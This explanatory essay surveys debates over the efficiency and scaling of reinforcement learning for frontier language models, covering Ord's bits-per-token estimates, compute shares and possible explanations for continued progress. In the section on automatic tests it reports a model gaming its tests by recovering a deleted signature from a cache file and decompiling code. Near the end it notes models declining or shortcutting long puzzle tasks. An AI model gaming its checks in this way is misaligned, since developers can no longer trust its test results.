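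Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He assumed that each token takes the same amount of computation in both. Pretraining gives a model at most about 16 bits of information per token, and he put the figure at about 3 bits for most of training, because a partly trained model can already predict much of the text. As a check, he noted that GPT-4's roughly 10¹² parameters can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

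For reinforcement learning, Ord had to guess the length of an attempt, since the leading laboratories rarely publish it. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Ord assumed at least 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, he guessed that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. By these figures, pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning with 10,000-token attempts, and three million times as much as with million-token attempts. The information per token is inversely proportional to the length of the attempt, which is another form of Cotra's assumption about the horizon.

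Ord warned that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author had at first agreed with Ord, takes this second point much further. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes brings strong gains in ten. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides a signal at every token, so by Ord's count it should work far better than reinforcement learning, but it works less well. The author speculates that most tokens in an attempt have little to do with its success, so learning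 to predict them adds noise, while the single reward concerns only the result the developer wants.

The comparison with imitation is good evidence that counting bits overstates how much compute is needed to train on long attempts. Longer attempts still take more compute per reward, because the algorithm has to generate a whole attempt to get one.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord also estimated how much models improve when developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows o1's AIME score rising with the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the computation used to answer. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale and cover about a hundredfold increase.

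Using 100 times as much computation to answer questions raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord took the second slope to be half the first, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much. The rise from 33% to 66% implies a factor of about 4,000, but a later chart supports his round figure. In that chart, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. The last tenfold increase came in training o3.

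Ord then made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each GPT generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Earlier studies suggest that matching one of those improvements would take about a thousand times as much of the computation a model uses to answer. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as that, so Ord concluded that it would take a millionfold increase.

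Developers could accept poor returns from reinforcement learning at first because they were using so little of it. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% of the pretraining computation to 10%, total training computation rises by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected ten or a hundred times more reinforcement learning to bring "another jump or two" in reasoning ability, after which further gains would require large increases in total computation.

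Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is too little data to support the 10,000-fold figure. The slopes come from few points, and outsiders do not know the training details. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a common one. Doubling the slope would halve the number of orders of magnitude, reducing Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the cost.

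There is also a gap between Ord's two arguments. If reinforcement learning always provided a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining, it would need 10,000 times as much computation to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase would help as much as it does in pretraining. For the slope to be shallower, something has to get worse during training, such as attempts getting longer. Suppose attempts lengthen in proportion to the number already made. Computation then grows with the square of the number of attempts, so a hundredfold increase in computation allows only ten times as many attempts, and the slope halves. Ord estimates that the slope for reinforcement learning is a third of the slope for pretraining. Longer attempts could therefore explain a good part of the difference, and developers could avoid that part by keeping attempts short.

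### Reinforcement learning's share of training

Leading laboratories rarely publish how they divide their computation. Ord collected what was public in 2025, including a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4. The coding company Cursor has since disclosed more than most. The first of its disclosures, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, describes a model trained with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor. Digital Applied (2026) relays an outside estimate for a later Cursor model, Composer 2.5.

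| Model | Share of training computation | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | about 1% | Ord's estimate |
| o3, April 2025 | perhaps 9% | an illustration by Ord |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 50% | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |
| Composer 1.5, early 2026 | more than 50% | Cursor, for all training after pretraining |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | about 85% | an estimate relayed by Digital Applied, for all of Cursor's own later training |

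Grok 4 is the best example here, because xAI paid for both phases of training a leading general model. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the same level but were probably close. Cursor's figures are less typical because it built Composer 2.5 on an open model from Moonshot, so it did not have to choose between spending on pretraining and on later training. It also needed the model to be good mainly at programming.

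Research on how best to divide a fixed budget suggests giving reinforcement learning a smaller share than xAI did. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models that had switched to reinforcement learning at different points in pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. On small budgets, extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weaker pretrained model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) similarly found, in theory, that pretraining should get the largest share and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Both results come from settings far simpler than the training of a leading model, so they are weak evidence that xAI spent too much on reinforcement learning.

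The shares also depend on whether one counts FLOP or chip time. Chips do fewer useful operations per second in reinforcement learning because the model writes its attempts one token at a time. Epoch AI assumes in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time. If xAI's chart counts chip time, then at those rates reinforcement learning accounted for half of Grok 4's training cost but only a third of its FLOP. None of the shares includes the experiments developers run to design tasks and tune training, and Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research computation at all three companies it examined.

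Training on longer tasks is expensive, but the largest companies can afford it. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a rough estimate of $0.10 to $1 for a long attempt at a software task. At 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, that comes to $10 to $1,000 per task, or $10 million to $1 billion for a million tasks. The post's guess for OpenAI's spending in 2025 is around $30 billion.

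### Testing Cotra's guess

Cotra guessed in 2022 that reinforcement learning would use many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. Whether she was right depends on whether data is counted in attempts or in tokens.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on ten trillion tokens and then spends the same amount of computation on reinforcement learning, where each token takes as much computation as in pretraining. The model makes a billion attempts if each is 10,000 tokens long, or ten million if each is a million tokens long. Cotra was right by a factor of 10,000 to a million if we compare the number of attempts with the number of pretraining tokens, but wrong if we count tokens in both phases, because the totals are equal.

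Cotra's formula counts each attempt as one data point, so if the two phases use equal computation, the training horizon is only about two subjective seconds. At the 85% share estimated for Composer 2.5, it is just under seven seconds. Both are below the 32-second midpoint of her short scenario, although each attempt may last subjective hours.

So reinforcement learning has become a large expense without taking any known model out of the short-horizon range. But models trained this way are not yet transformative, and the remaining skills might need far more long attempts than programming and mathematics have.

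### Patel's question

In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (April 2026), Patel asked why progress seemed as fast as ever, or faster, despite two reasons to expect a slowdown. First, as tasks get longer, a model must do days of work before anyone can tell whether it did the work correctly, so each unit of computation brings less reward. Second, developers had increased reinforcement learning by many orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and o3 and could not do so again soon.

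The contest drew more than 600 essays, but none of the three winning essays that the Dwarkesh Podcast published answers this question. They discuss how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money, what countries outside the AI supply chain should do, and how AI companies could make a profit. Bloggers have answered the question directly, and other research supports or weakens their answers. A strong start from pretraining and the transfer of skills from shorter tasks seem to explain the most.

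### A strong start from pretraining

A pretrained model already succeeds at some tasks, so it gets useful rewards from the start. By Patel's formula, a model that passes 0.1% of the time learns about 0.011 bits per attempt, while one that passes 10% of the time learns 0.47 bits. The higher pass rate would offset a fortyfold increase in the length of attempts.

Many developers improve the model's starting point for reinforcement learning by first continuing pretraining on material that resembles the target tasks, a stage called mid-training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that this teaches most of the necessary behaviour while every token still provides a signal, so the model has little left to learn through reinforcement learning. Cursor's experience fits this account. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company trained its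 base model further on code-heavy data and found that better predictions in this phase led to better results from reinforcement learning.

*Why is AI still scaling?*, a post from 12 Grams of Carbon, goes further and argues that better pretraining has contributed far more to progress than reinforcement learning. In this view, pretraining limits what a model can do, and reinforcement learning brings the model up to that limit. The post points out that several of the largest improvements, including Claude Opus 4.5, came with newly pretrained models.

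A strong base model explains why reinforcement learning works at all on long tasks, but new pretraining cannot account for all the progress since 2024. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and GPT-5, so 18 months of gains came from reinforcement learning and other later training.

### Tasks of graded length

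Developers can also use a curriculum, in which tasks get harder as the model improves. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor reports that its model began to solve most of its training problems partway through the run. The company then selected and created harder ones, and in total used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version.

Training on tasks of graded difficulty keeps the chance of success near 50%, where each reward is most informative. This prevents the exponential growth in compute that Motwani and colleagues calculated for tasks that a model almost never completes. But a pass-or-fail attempt gives at most one bit of information, even on a perfectly chosen task, so an attempt of a million tokens still provides a hundredth as much information per token as one of 10,000. The compute needed therefore still grows linearly with task length, as in Cotra's formula.

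The linear cost matters less if a model can handle tasks longer than any it trained on. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for this ability. Some recent models keep improving as they use more computation on a task, well past the most they used on any one task in training. Tillman thinks this is newer than the general benefit of longer reasoning, and that laboratories are still learning to exploit it by managing a model's context better and using teams of agents.

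Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to summarize its progress whenever it filled its context window and then continue from the summary, repeating this several times on hard problems. A model that can do this reliably could work for longer than any of its training attempts lasted.

Compute extrapolation undermines the first half of Patel's puzzle. If a model trained on attempts of 100,000 tokens can make good use of a million, the developer needs only a tenth of the computation per reward that training on million-token attempts would require. Nobody has shown how far this extrapolation extends, and small models in controlled experiments have sometimes failed at tasks only twice as long as those they trained on.

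### Partial credit and automatic tests

A developer can get more than one bit from an attempt by grading it on a scale instead of marking it pass or fail. Eight equally likely grades would give three bits. Ord accepted that partial credit could help, but doubted that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score. A hundredfold increase in task length would outweigh that gain.

Feedback within the attempt is more promising, because longer attempts can contain more of it. Cursor gives the example of an attempt with hundreds of software tool calls, where a single call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model towards those probabilities without the hint. This targets the particular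 mistake, while the final reward still covers the whole attempt. Cursor used the method for several behaviours, including coding style, but did not report how much computation it saved.

Automatic tests also make it cheap to produce rewards in large numbers. In one of Cursor's methods, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check the result. Models can learn to cheat such tests, though. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled code to reconstruct a missing interface.

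These methods explain rapid progress in programming better than progress elsewhere, because software comes with tests and error messages that a business plan lacks. Patel noted that even in its work on R1, DeepSeek had found it hard to score intermediate reasoning steps usefully.

### More efficient use of computation

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggests that labs may have learned to get orders of magnitude more out of the same chips, largely by fixing mistakes. He repeats a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the total, which would have spoiled the results.

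Redwood Research's post gives a reason to doubt that such mistakes matter so much. A company could always train at a quarter of the scale until it solved its problems, so avoiding mistakes should rarely be worth more than a fourfold increase in computation, or about half a year of progress. Better algorithms and training tasks could be worth more. But the post argues that companies have been improving their tasks all along, so these improvements help keep progress on trend.

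Other evidence suggests that efficiency has improved. Anthropic says that most Claude models of 2026 took at most a fifth of the training computation estimated for Grok 4. Models have less clearly become better at learning from each example. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) argues that developers have mainly broadened and improved the data. The training is also still expensive. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell, Lambert (2026) said that the resources required are rapidly putting this work out of reach for many researchers, as happened with pretraining by early 2023.

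Some of the progress also came from computation that developers don't count as training. Ord found that the first reasoning models owed most of their gains to longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example from Anthropic. Reinforcement learning made the extra reasoning useful, but users pay for that reasoning each time they run the model. Ord had expected longer reasoning to keep producing gains, so fast progress since 2025 does not by itself refute his estimates. Epoch AI agrees about the source of the gains but expects the expense to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year.

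### Whether progress is as fast as it seems

Goedecke's other explanation is that people are poor judges of progress. They can easily see the mistakes of a model less capable than they are, but they have trouble ranking models that are more capable. Almost everyone noticed the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but people might not notice a slowdown among today's models.

This can't be the whole answer, because METR's measured task horizons, which don't depend on anyone's impression of a model, have grown faster since 2024. But METR's tasks are scored automatically, like the tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. Ord suspected that because this kind of training provides little information, a model would improve greatly at what it practised and less at other things, whereas pretraining on broad text had improved many skills at once. Patel saw signs of this in models that excel at programming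 contests but leave foreseeable bugs in ordinary code. The much lower success rates on everyday work inside the laboratories also fit this pattern. Progress may therefore have slowed on some kinds of work that benchmarks rarely cover.

Goedecke also doubts that longer tasks always require much more intelligence. In one experiment, models failed at large versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. He found that they had refused to attempt the hundreds of moves required, although they could easily have written a program to make them. He guesses that practice on long attempts made models less likely to give up or take shortcuts. This persistence could greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes, and a model might learn it from comparatively few rewards.
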